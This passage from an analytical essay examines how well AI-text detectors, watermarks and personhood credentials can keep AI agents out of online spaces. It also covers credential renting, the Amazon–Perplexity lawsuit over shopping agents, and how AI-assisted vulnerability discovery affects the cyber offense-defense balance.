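The strongest evidence in favor of detectors comes from Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, reviews, résumés and excerpts from novels, and had four leading models write counterparts of similar length and substance. With the cutoff halfway up each detector's scale, the results were:

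| Detector | Human passages flagged | Machine passages missed, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1–3% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–3% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 3–37% |
| RoBERTa (open source) | 95% | 0.5–2% |

RoBERTa missed few AI-written passages because it flagged nearly every passage as AI-written. Pangram also did well on passages of fewer than 50 words, although it flagged 2.5% of the shortest restaurant reviews written by people. Jabarian and Imas expect the results to change as models and detectors develop, and recommend regular public audits.

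The research group Epoch AI found similar results when it tested detector versions from June 2026. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages of about 500 words each, and caught almost everything that three newer models wrote from a short prompt. OriginalityAI flagged 4% of the human passages, most of them fiction. When the models imitated a particular author's style, the three detectors missed 10–18% of the passages overall and 24–29% of the scientific ones.

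A detector with no false flags in 495 passages could still have a false positive rate above zero. If the passages are treated as independent, a true rate as high as 0.6% would produce no false flags about one time in 20. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also reports no errors by Pangram or GPTZero, but its human sample was only 200 texts.

Most people are poor at recognizing AI text, but Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found that people who often use ChatGPT for writing detect it accurately. This may help explain why experienced moderators catch as much as they do. Their skill is less useful to a large platform, which can't have an expert read every post.

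Detectors agree less often on published writing than the test results might suggest. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used GPTZero to check 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labeled AI-written and half human-written. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram had labeled AI-written and GPTZero labeled human-written. Nobody knows which detector was right, because there was no record of how the articles were written.

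### Human text that a model has rewritten

Many people write a draft and then ask a chatbot to improve it. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, tested whether detectors that catch fully machine-written text also catch this kind of writing. They took 1,800 human texts from news articles, stories and web pages. Four small, freely downloadable models wrote new texts on the same topics, rewrote the human texts, and rewrote their own texts.

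The two best of the five detectors they tested gave these results at a 1% false positive rate:

| Type of text | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| Written directly by a model | 91% | 94% |
| Written by a model, then rewritten by the same model | 78% | 83% |
| Written by a person, then rewritten by a model | 31% | 15% |

The detectors still caught most of the machine text that a model had rewritten, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the drop. Something from the human original seems to survive the rewriting and lower the score. Detection also depended on how heavily the models changed the text. Perrone and Romano didn't test commercial detectors or the largest models, so the exact percentages may not apply to them.

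Whether a detector needs to catch AI rewrites of human writing depends on the rule it enforces. Hacker News prohibits AI-edited comments, so a detector that caught 15–31% of them would miss most of these violations. A city that wants to know what residents think of a bus lane might not mind missing comments in which a chatbot reworded a resident's own opinion.

Other detectors can mistake human writing for a machine's. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64–80% of human-written research abstracts after light AI editing, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. Yet more than 96% of machine-rewritten abstracts escaped detection after a tool had disguised them. An author who used AI only for permitted editing could therefore face more suspicion than one who concealed its use. Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram largely resistant to the disguising tool they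 tried, so the result for disguised text doesn't hold for every such tool.

### New models and altered text

A detector can also lose accuracy when a new model comes out. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT. They trained detectors on some versions and tested them on others, again at a 1% false positive rate.

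Detectors trained on the model version they were judging caught a median of 99.9% of its rewrites. When trained only on the same company's earlier versions, they caught more than 85% for 18 of 20 new releases, but only 27% for GPT-5 and 4% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Those two versions also differed most from their predecessors in vocabulary, so a sample of a new model's writing may give some warning that existing detectors will miss it.

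Training detectors on newer models doesn't solve the problem by itself, because people still use old models and old text remains in circulation. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites.

Nakajima and Mizuno tried two ways to cover all 23 versions. Running 23 specialized detectors together caught nearly everything but flagged 12% of human abstracts, because each detector flagged only 1% but they often flagged different ones. A single detector trained on all the versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

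Pangram made a similar trade-off. It flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed between 6.5% (GPT-5) and 80% (Muse-Glimmer) of rewrites, depending on the model. Pangram retired the tested version at the end of September 2026, so its replacement may perform differently.

Small changes to human writing can also cause detectors to make errors. Robustness tests usually alter only the machine text, but people's writing also changes when they correct or format it. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, therefore made the same alterations to human and machine text. They tested nine detectors, mostly research tools, on two collections of text.

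When only the machine text was altered, as is usual in such tests, the alteration appeared to make it easier to detect in 39 of 162 combinations of detector and alteration. None of these apparent gains remained significant when the human text was altered too. The alterations made human writing score more like machine writing, and in the worst cases a cutoff meant to flag 1% of human texts flagged nearly all of them. Cleaning up the text before scoring it reversed some of these effects, including the worst of the false flags.

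Very short texts also caused errors. One detector flagged 61% of human passages cut to 50 words as AI-written. Another kept its false positive rate at 1%, but its detection rate fell from 72% to 32%. Many comments and police tips are about 50 words long.

### What happens with 100,000 posts

Even a detector with a low false positive rate can wrongly flag many people when most posts are human. Suppose a forum receives 100,000 posts, each from a different account, and machines write 5% of them. A detector with a 1% false positive rate will wrongly flag 950 of the 95,000 human posters, however many machine posts it catches.

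The detector also catches 4,600 machine posts if its detection rate is 92%, roughly what the best detectors in ARB achieved on text written directly by a model. If the rate is 15%, the lower figure for rewritten human text, it catches 750, and most of the accounts it flags belong to people who did nothing wrong. The table also includes a more cautious detector, with error rates close to Pangram's on Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

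| Detection rate | False positive rate | Machine posts caught | People flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 1% | 4,600 | 950 | 83% |
| 15% | 1% | 750 | 950 | 44% |
| 20% | 0.02% | 1,000 | 19 | 98% |

The cautious detector misses four machine posts in five, but a moderator can take its flags seriously. A post it doesn't flag could easily be machine-made, so the detector is better suited to deciding when to act against particular posts than to certifying that a forum's posts are all written by people.

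The share of correct flags also depends on how common machine posts are. If *p* is the share of posts that are machine-made, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are correct = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If only 0.5% of posts were machine-made, the first detector in the table would produce 460 correct flags and 995 false ones. If half were machine-made, it would produce 46,000 correct flags and 500 false ones. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) uses the same reasoning to explain why a teacher shouldn't read "98% AI-generated" as a 98% chance that a student cheated. That chance depends partly on how many students submit AI-written essays, which can't be estimated from one essay. The percentage may also mean something else, such as the share of sentences that resemble AI writing.

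The more a person posts, the more likely a detector is to wrongly flag them at least once. If it wrongly flags 1% of a person's posts and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in 100 posts is 63%. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false positive rates for individual essays from before ChatGPT, but higher rates for university applicants, who submitted several essays. Counting "mixed" verdicts as AI and accepting less confident verdicts raised GPTZero's false positive rate per essay about tenfold.

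In 2026, the AI conference NeurIPS screened one of its tracks with Pangram and rejected 178 of about 970 submissions (18.4%) without review, according to Nakajima and Mizuno. If Pangram wrongly flags full papers as rarely as it does abstracts, it probably flagged at most one or two papers written entirely by humans. But that rate doesn't show how much AI help the rejected authors had used, or how many machine-written papers got through.

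### The limit for any detector

Better detectors could reduce these errors, but there may be a limit to how much. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) proves a bound on the performance of any detector, including ones not yet invented.

**Total variation** (TV) measures how much machine and human writing differ. It is the largest difference that any rule for flagging text can achieve between the share of machine texts it flags and the share of human texts it flags. TV is 0 if machines are as likely as people to produce any given text, and 1 if no text could come from both.

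**AUROC** measures how well a particular detector ranks machine texts above human texts. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The bound is

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

The bound on AUROC follows from the definition of total variation distance (TV). At any cutoff, the detection rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV, and it can't exceed 100%. AUROC is the area under the curve of detection rate against false positive rate. The area under the highest possible curve is (1 − TV)²/2 + TV(1 − TV) for the rising part plus TV for the flat part, which adds up to the bound, 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

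If TV is 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a 1% false positive rate, no detector could catch more than 21% of machine texts. On the forum with 100,000 posts, a detector would catch at most 1,050 machine posts while wrongly flagging 950 human posts. To catch 90% of machine texts at the same false positive rate, TV would have to be at least 0.89.

The mathematics doesn't determine the value of TV. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that it shrinks as models get better at imitating people, and support this with experiments on artificial data and on GPT-2, an early language model. Later evidence suggests that TV depends heavily on what the model is asked to do. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram made no errors in telling human writing from text produced with plain prompts, which would be extremely unlikely if TV were small for those passages. Chatbots have recognizable habits,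 and their makers have little reason to remove every one. Detection got worse when the models imitated an author, as expected if better imitation shrinks TV.

Poor results from one detector don't prove that TV is small either. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, compared 92 passages from US government publications with AI rewrites in a stereotypical AI style. Four established detectors had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.72. Jev, a general-purpose decision model given only the text and a question about who had produced it, scored 0.94, so the texts differed in ways that most of the detectors missed. However, at its ordinary cutoff, Jev labeled 24% of the human originals as AI.

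TV also varies with the kind of writing. Schnell points out that a schoolchild, a novelist and a scientist working in a second language write differently, and that a model's style changes with the prompt. A detector can therefore do very well on one kind of essay and badly on another, and it can wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others. Early detectors wrongly flagged many essays by non-native English speakers.

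### More text from each author

The bound applies to whatever text the detector sees, so a detector that sees more text can do better. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) showed that the total variation distance (TV) between collections of human and machine text approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples from a source grows. Detection is therefore possible in principle as long as the two kinds of writing differ at all.

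For example, suppose that 60% of machine posts and 40% of human posts contain a certain phrase, and that nothing else distinguishes them. TV for a single post is 0.2, and judging by the phrase is right 60% of the time. With 25 posts from one account, judging by whether most of them contain the phrase is right about 85% of the time, and TV rises to about 0.69. With 101 posts, accuracy is about 98% and TV is about 0.96.

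The two results are compatible. Sadasivan and colleagues consider what happens as machine writing gets closer to human writing, while Chakraborty and colleagues consider how much evidence is needed to detect whatever difference remains.

The reply helps a platform with long-lived accounts more than it helps a police tip line, which may receive a single paragraph from someone it never hears from again. It also requires the samples to come from the same kind of source, so it doesn't cover a member who writes half their posts and generates the rest. An operator with 5,000 accounts can post once from each, so no account supplies much evidence. A platform could still combine the posts if it could tell from its records that the accounts belonged together.

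### Watermarks

A model's maker can also make its text easier to recognize by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. In one scheme that Sadasivan and colleagues describe, the software sorts the possible next tokens (words or parts of words) into a "green list" and the rest, using a secret rule and the previous token. The model then chooses green tokens more often, and a detector that has the secret rule counts them.

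Suppose half of all words are green at each step. A 200-word human text would contain about 100 green words, while a watermarked one might contain 140. A person would reach 140 by chance less than once in ten million texts. The watermark increases TV in the bound by deliberately making machine text different from human text. Shorter texts provide weaker evidence. A 50-word comment with the same proportion of green words would have 35, and about one in 300 human comments of that length would have at least that many by chance.

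Watermarking works only if whoever runs the model adds the watermark, and a person who runs a downloadable model on their own computer can choose software that doesn't. Rewording a text can also weaken the pattern that a detector looks for. So although a watermark is good evidence that a particular model produced a text, the lack of one doesn't show that a person wrote it.

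## Can a credential keep agents out when people can lend it?

Credentials avoid the errors of text detectors because they don't depend on what a visitor writes. But a credential proves only that a person vouches for a client, meaning the browser or other program that contacts the site. That person may be at the keyboard or may have handed the job to an AI agent.

Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a holder could hand a verified account to an AI agent, as Porcelli notes, and Porcelli's own design deliberately allows it. That leaves open how many agents can get in on borrowed credentials, and at what price.

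### Delegation, renting and theft

An agent can get to use Maria's credential in three ways. She can delegate, openly letting the agent act under her credential, for instance by asking an assistant to file her comment on the bus lane. She can rent it out, so that a stranger's agent files whatever comment the stranger wants. Or malware on her laptop can steal her stored tokens without her knowing.

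The city might welcome the first comment and would want to discard the other two. But under Porcelli's token design, all three arrive with the same kind of evidence: a code for the issuer's key, a random number and the issuer's blind signature. The cases differ in whether Maria agreed and whose wishes the agent follows, and the token records neither.

The city could find out more by asking commenters for their names and phoning a sample of them, but then the consultation would no longer be anonymous. A face check at the moment of use, such as World's Face Auth, reveals less because the comparison happens on Maria's phone. It would stop a thief who had copied her credential but couldn't match her face. It wouldn't stop people from renting out their credentials, because a seller can look into the camera whenever the buyer asks.

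Punishing sellers is also difficult. A site that notices abuse can end the session or slow it down, but it can't identify the visitor or block them for the rest of the epoch. The issuer can refuse to supply more tokens, but it never sees what anyone did with the earlier ones. If a buyer uses Maria's token for spam, she loses little besides that token, which is less than a member of a small forum risks by breaking its rules.

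When *k* = 1, the quota helps a victim of theft discover it. Maria will learn that someone has taken her place when she tries to take part and the consultation rejects her. With 200 tokens, she would probably never notice that one was missing.

### Idena's hidden pools

Idena, a proof-of-personhood network, shows how far renting can go. It verified people with tests that everyone took at the same time, as Douceur's theory requires, so that nobody could take two. Such a test can limit each person to one account, but it can't stop them from giving someone else the key afterward.

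Many Idena participants gave others access to their keys. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024), as summarized by Porcelli, found that the network broke up into hidden pools. Most were run by "puppeteers" who at best paid participants for that access. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts. If they had voted together, they would have needed only one in six of the remaining accounts for a majority.

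The failure is awkward for supporters of credentials because the test itself may have worked. Even if every account in a pool had a different real person behind it, a few operators would still have controlled the network.

A state identity wallet should be harder to give away than an Idena key, because the credential is bound to a device and its owner may need it to deal with a bank or a tax office. But Porcelli's version with tokens loses some of this protection, since Maria could sell the tokens in her browser and keep the wallet.

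AI agents may also be able to do the recruiting, by hiring people to pass checks that only a person can pass. Mehta, in another study that Porcelli cites, describes a marketplace where AI agents post paid tasks for human workers. A third of the postings came through channels that let software submit tasks directly. The tasks included credential fraud and getting around authentication, at a median price of $25.

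That price is for a task, and nobody knows yet what it would cost to rent a personhood credential for a month. Few sites require one, so people have had little reason to rent one.

### The price of 1,000 identities

Suppose an operator wants *M* identities on one site during one epoch, and each rented person costs *w*. A person can supply at most *k* identities, so the operator needs at least *M*/*k* people and pays at least *w* · *M*/*k*. If the site accepts several issuers, *k* is the total of their quotas. Taking Mehta's $25 as an illustrative price, 1,000 identities would cost:

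| Quota (*k*) | People needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | $25,000 |
| 5 | 200 | $5,000 |
| 200 | 5 | $125 |

The solver services that Ousat and colleagues tested charged at most $5 for 1,000 CAPTCHAs. With a credential where *k* = 1, an identity would therefore cost at least 5,000 times as much as a solved CAPTCHA. With *k* = 200, the quota an avid reader might need under Porcelli's token design, it could cost only 25 times as much.

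An operator will pay if an identity is worth more than *w*/*k*. At *k* = 1, someone copying a news archive from a site that allows 60 pages an hour and two-hour sessions would get 120 pages from each $25 rental. That is about 21 cents a page, which would make bulk copying expensive. At *k* = 200, the same $25 buys 24,000 pages, at about a tenth of a cent each.

A ticket reseller is harder to deter. If a concert site sells one ticket per person and the reseller makes $100 on each, renting 1,000 people's credentials at $25 each costs $25,000 and brings in $100,000. The credential still helps a little, because the reseller has to share a quarter of the takings with the people who lend theirs, but it doesn't get many more tickets to fans.

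The true price may be lower than $25. Porcelli argues that at *k* = 1 a person has "nothing to sell but oneself", since seller and buyer can't both appear on the site. Selling is a sacrifice for someone who cares about the bus lane, but most residents never comment on such things and would give up nothing.

A buyer can also spread the cost of a token across sites, because each stored token works once at every site that accepts its issuer. A $25 token used on 50 sites costs 50 cents per site. Sites that compare records can link visits made with the same token, which would matter to Maria but may not bother a spammer.

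The operator also has to rent again each epoch and may find few sellers, both of which push the price up. If only residents of a town of 20,000 could take part in the consultation, an operator who wanted 1,000 identities at *k* = 1 would have to recruit one resident in 20. At least one of them would probably tell the city. If each of the 1,000 sellers independently had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that none did would be about one in 23,000.

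If one seller confessed, the city would know that someone had bought comments, but the blind tokens wouldn't show which comments came from the other 999 sellers. The city could only rerun the consultation or give it less weight.

### Making renting riskier

Porcelli mentions two cryptographic deterrents that expose sellers to a risk they can't control. One is a token that reveals its owner after more than *N* uses in the same context. A standard way to build such a token comes from digital cash. Each use discloses one point on a secret line, which crosses the vertical axis at a number that identifies the owner.

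Say Maria's number is 7 and her line is *y* = 7 + 3*x*. When she first uses the token, the site picks *x* = 2 and receives *y* = 13. Infinitely many lines pass through that point, so the site learns nothing about her. If a buyer uses the token again and the site picks *x* = 5, it receives *y* = 22. The slope must be (22 − 13) / (5 − 2) = 3, so the line crosses the *y*-axis at 13 − 2 · 3 = 7, and the site has identified Maria. If the limit is *N* uses, with *N* greater than 1, the line becomes a curve that takes *N* + 1 points to determine.

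This would give Maria a reason not to trust a careless buyer with her token. But a buyer who stayed within the limit would not expose anyone, so the method enforces the quota better than it prevents renting.

The other deterrent makes the token "betrayable", meaning that a seller who helps a buyer redeem it risks letting the buyer steal the secret behind it. If a seller thinks there is a 5% chance of this, a $25 payment isn't worth the risk when losing the secret would cost more than $500. That might deter someone whose secret protects valuable accounts, but a puppeteer who wants to keep a pool running for years has good reason to treat sellers fairly. Making the secret more valuable also makes ordinary theft more harmful.

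Neither deterrent is a standard, and Porcelli says that fitting them to his token design would require a new cryptographic component in the wallet.

### From excluding agents to counting and naming them

People can lend their credentials to agents, and many want agents to shop or book for them, so some designers now focus on the conditions under which agents may enter.

In a March 2026 white paper, World promotes proof of personhood partly as a way to help people's agents, which would be "not blocked as bots but recognized to act on a human's behalf", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Are we human or are we agents*. World's AgentKit, a developer tool also from March, lets a verified person delegate to an agent. The company's October tools for banks combine liveness checks, cryptographic credentials and AI agent verification, according to Singal (2026), *World brings biometric proof of human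 to banking and AI agents*.

World also still sells human-only verification. In *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, Nusca (2026) reports that Zoom, Bain Capital and VanEck Funds are adopting its technology to keep out malicious bots. On Zoom calls, a blue badge marks participants who have passed World's checks. A colleague who sees Maria's badge wants Maria herself on the screen, so an agent in her place would defeat the badge's purpose even if she had given it permission.

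Many other uses only require counting the people behind the agents. If a shop offers one free trial per customer, Maria could send 20 agents and still get only one trial, because all 20 would present the same nullifier. The shop doesn't need to know whether she or an agent filled in the form.

A separate approach is to have agents identify themselves. With Web Bot Auth, a standard that an Internet Engineering Task Force working group is developing, the company that runs an agent publishes a public key in a directory. The agent signs each request with the matching private key, and the site checks the signature before applying its own policy. The signature identifies the company even when the agent moves to a new network address.

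In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, South (2025) calls this a "passport for agents". Like a passport, it gives little indication of what the holder will do, and it includes nothing about the user. A hostile agent can also choose not to sign, so the scheme affects hostile agents only if a site treats unsigned visitors with more suspicion. The site would then need a detector or a credential again. South warns that this could produce a two-tiered web in which sites admit identified, trusted agents and restrict anonymous ones.

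South also proposes that agents that operate a browser stop impersonating their users, as they do now, and use explicit delegation instead. The access token would name both the user who granted authority and the agent that received it. Maria's bank could then let her agent read her balance but not add a new payee, and its records would show whether Maria or the agent had tried to add one.

This gives up the anonymity that personhood credentials protect. It may suit a bank, which already knows its customers, better than a support group. South notes that a log detailed enough for an audit can also become a record of someone's behavior across services. He suggests zero-knowledge proofs as a possible remedy, though combining them with existing identity standards remains hard.

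Consent is another weak point, because a person with dozens of agents could face thousands of permission requests and start approving them without reading them. An agent might also pass part of its task to a second agent, which passes part of that to a third. Each step should narrow the permissions, but if Maria cancels the first agent's authority, the cancellation may not reach the others in time. South suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows, much as the quota limits identities, so that agents can do only limited damage before a cancellation reaches them.

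Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) explain in *AI Identity* why it is hard to give each agent a unique credential, as each person would have. Anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can run many copies at once. Without special hardware, a site can't establish that it is dealing with one particular copy. An agent may also keep no memory between sessions, and its behavior can change when someone edits its instructions, so even a valid credential can't guarantee what the agent will do.

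Their review of about 80 sources found no technical standard that covers the whole process of delegation, from granting authority to tracing what a chain of agents did with it. Organizations have also been slow to use the methods that exist. Only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities, according to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite. The rest run them on shared keys or on credentials inherited from human staff, so lending credentials to agents is already routine inside companies.

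A limit of one identity per agent would barely constrain an operator, who can make another agent by copying a file. Any useful quota has to count people or organizations instead.

These arrangements still amount to segregation if the site's aim is to exclude programs with no accountable person or company behind them, and at a low quota they also stop one person from flooding a vote. But because they admit delegated agents, they don't keep a space human-only. A support group whose members want to talk to one another would gain very little from knowing that a real person had sent each chatbot.

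### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

A human-only community might decide to refuse agents even when their users are genuine members. A lawsuit between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity tests how much legal help a site can expect if it does. Amazon's store isn't a human-only community, but the company wants to decide which agents may shop there. Proof of personhood would not settle the dispute, because the agents act for real customers with ordinary Amazon accounts.

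Perplexity's Comet browser includes an Assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it wouldn't authorize the company's AI products to use its store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026). Perplexity declined to identify the Assistant in the "user-agent string", the line of text that identifies a browser to a site. Doing so would have let Amazon recognize and block the Assistant.

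Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main US law against hacking) and a similar California statute. A 2016 appeals court decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, seemed to favor Amazon. It held that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users voluntarily shared their login details, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains.

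In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. On that view, a site does not have to accept an agent just because a customer has let it use their account.

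The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the injunction on August 4. Its reasoning depended on how the Assistant works, which Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes. The Comet browser runs on the customer's computer. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions such as where to click. Only the browser contacts Amazon. The court concluded that the customer accesses Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity does not.

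Amazon had argued that servers directing an agent through protected pages are not passive. The judges were wary of extending a criminal law that far, partly because customers who used the Assistant might then face criminal liability too. The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the result as legally and technically correct.

The ruling is narrow. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court as writing that it does "not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The court leaves open other claims against Perplexity and notes in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. An agent whose maker's servers contact a store directly might also fare worse in court, and Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid such connections.

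On September 10, the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and the August ruling stayed in place. Amazon then turned to contract law. On September 21, it filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

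Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon's store saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent was violating conditions the customers had agreed to. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture customers' login details, while Meta says that Muse can't see passwords. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it believes should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

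So the August ruling doesn't oblige a site to admit its users' agents. It makes it harder to use anti-hacking law against the company that supplies an agent like Comet's, and leaves the site to block the agent or enforce its terms against its own customers. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who runs the blog, says that relying on such terms could put people at serious legal risk for visiting a site without first checking its conditions. But he adds that Amazon had made its wishes clear, and that site operators need some legal power to keep out hostile visitors, even though they will claim more of it than they should.

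A site must also recognize an agent to block it. Amazon evidently recognized at least some visits from Muse, although the company says Muse doesn't identify itself. A volunteer-run forum with the same rule would have far less data for detecting agents.

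## Does defense keep pace with attack as agents multiply?

A forum that can handle this year's AI agents may face ten times as many next year, but by then it may also be able to run ten times as much defensive AI. Whether its members end up safer depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how the resources needed for a successful attack compare with those needed to prevent one.

Researchers disagree about how useful the idea of an offense-defense balance is. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that the term can refer to how likely attacks are, how much damage they do or how efficient each side is. It questions the value of asking which side has the advantage, because the goal is to help defenders either way. That is reasonable advice for a government choosing what research to fund, but a forum choosing between a filter and a credential needs to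 know whether the filter will still work against a much larger attack.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the balance between attack and defense can change as both sides spend more. People often express this balance as a fixed ratio, such as 3 to 1 if an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome a defense that cost $1 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe object that this assumes $6 million would be just enough to overcome $2 million. In the two cases they model in detail, land invasions and attacks through undiscovered software flaws, extra spending on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

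The invasion case shows why. Suppose a border has ten crossings, each with room for one division, and attackers need more than twice the defenders' strength to break through. If each side has one division, the defenders must spread theirs across all ten crossings, while the attackers can send theirs to one. After losses, 0.8 of a division gets through. With three divisions on each side, 1.2 get through. With five, the defenders can put half a division at every crossing, and nothing gets through.

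More troops help the attackers only while there are weak points to exploit, and a border has a limited number of those. The defenders' later advantage also requires that a fully defended crossing holds and that holding every crossing defeats the whole attack.

### Ten hidden flaws

In software, the weak points are flaws. Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day if attackers know about it and the developer doesn't. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a program has *N* flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. If the attacker makes *A* units of effort and the defender *D*, neither more than *N*, the attacker can expect to end up with

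*A* · (*N* − *D*) / *N* zero-days.

With 10 flaws, the attacker has 0.9 zero-days on average when each side puts in one unit of effort, 2.5 when each puts in five, and none when each puts in ten, because the defender has then found every flaw.

An attacker may need only one way in, so the chance of finding at least one usable flaw can matter more than the average. Suppose each side independently finds each flaw with probability *x*, and the defender repairs whatever it finds. The attacker can use a particular flaw with probability *x*(1 − *x*), and the chance of having at least one out of ten is

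1 − (1 − *x*(1 − *x*))¹⁰.

This chance is about 61% when *x* is 0.1, 94% when it is 0.5, 61% again when it is 0.9, and 9% when it is 0.99. A defender is therefore no safer when both sides find nine flaws in ten than when both find one in ten, and becomes safer only when *x* rises above 0.9.

Giving attackers and defenders the same *x* is a simplification, but both can use the same tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that software for detecting vulnerabilities may also help malicious users find ways to attack, and that work on defensive AI can shift the balance between attack and defense unpredictably.

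The model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides use similar AI, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this overlap to help defenders. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sides' discoveries, the attacker's chance at *x* = 0.5 falls from 94% to 74%.

A more doubtful assumption is that defenders repair everything they find. If they repair only a fraction *f* in time, the attacker can use a given flaw with probability *x*(1 − *fx*), and the chance of having at least one changes as follows:

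| Share of found flaws repaired (*f*) | *x* = 0.1 | *x* = 0.5 | *x* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 61% | 94% | 9% |
| 90% | 61% | 96% | 68% |
| 50% | 63% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |

The attacker's chance stops rising at *x* = 1/(2*f*). If defenders repair half or less of what they find, *x* can never exceed that value, so every improvement in search tools helps the attacker. Even if defenders find every flaw, a 90% chance of repairing each one leaves a 65% chance that at least one of the ten remains open.

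*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which concerns organizations that lag in security, similarly objects that defenders' late advantage exists only if companies invest in defense, and some may not.

### More flaws found, and somewhat more exploited

AI has greatly improved the search for flaws. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, language models' scores rose from under 20% at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The score doesn't measure *x*, because a test can include only known flaws.

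Public records show the same trend. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities for 2026 by November 13. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of what the company is seeing to AI-assisted search.

According to VulnCheck, attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, a share that has stayed steady. If the share was the same last year, the number of exploited vulnerabilities still rose from roughly 670 to 1,400, because more vulnerabilities were recorded.

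Other counts show smaller increases. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), a post from Cisco's security group Talos, reports that recorded vulnerabilities grew by 105% in a year and known exploited ones by 37%. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, up from 127 in all of 2025, or about two-thirds more per month. The lists evidently use different criteria, but they all show more exploitation, though not the collapse in security that a doubling of known flaws might cause.

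So far, AI seems to have helped people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them. Poireault (2026) reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that a VulnCheck researcher drew this conclusion in July, when attackers had exploited about 1% of AI-discovered vulnerabilities. The figure could rise, since attackers have had little time to exploit the newest discoveries and some attacks go unnoticed.

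The ten-flaw model also treats all flaws as equally useful to an attacker, which is a weakness if few are exploited. If defenders could predict which 1.4% attackers will exploit, repairing those quickly would do more good than repairing a random half of all flaws. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends choosing what to patch by evidence of exploitation, exposure of the affected systems and business impact.

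Attackers can also learn from repairs. Google's researchers attribute this year's rise in exploitation to the rapid use of high-risk flaws, not to a surge in new zero-days. They found that hackers are getting better at using AI to scan patches, which can reveal the flaws they fix. A repair therefore helps attackers find victims who haven't installed it yet. In the model, *f* must count only repairs that users receive before attackers exploit the flaw.

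### How many flaws get repaired

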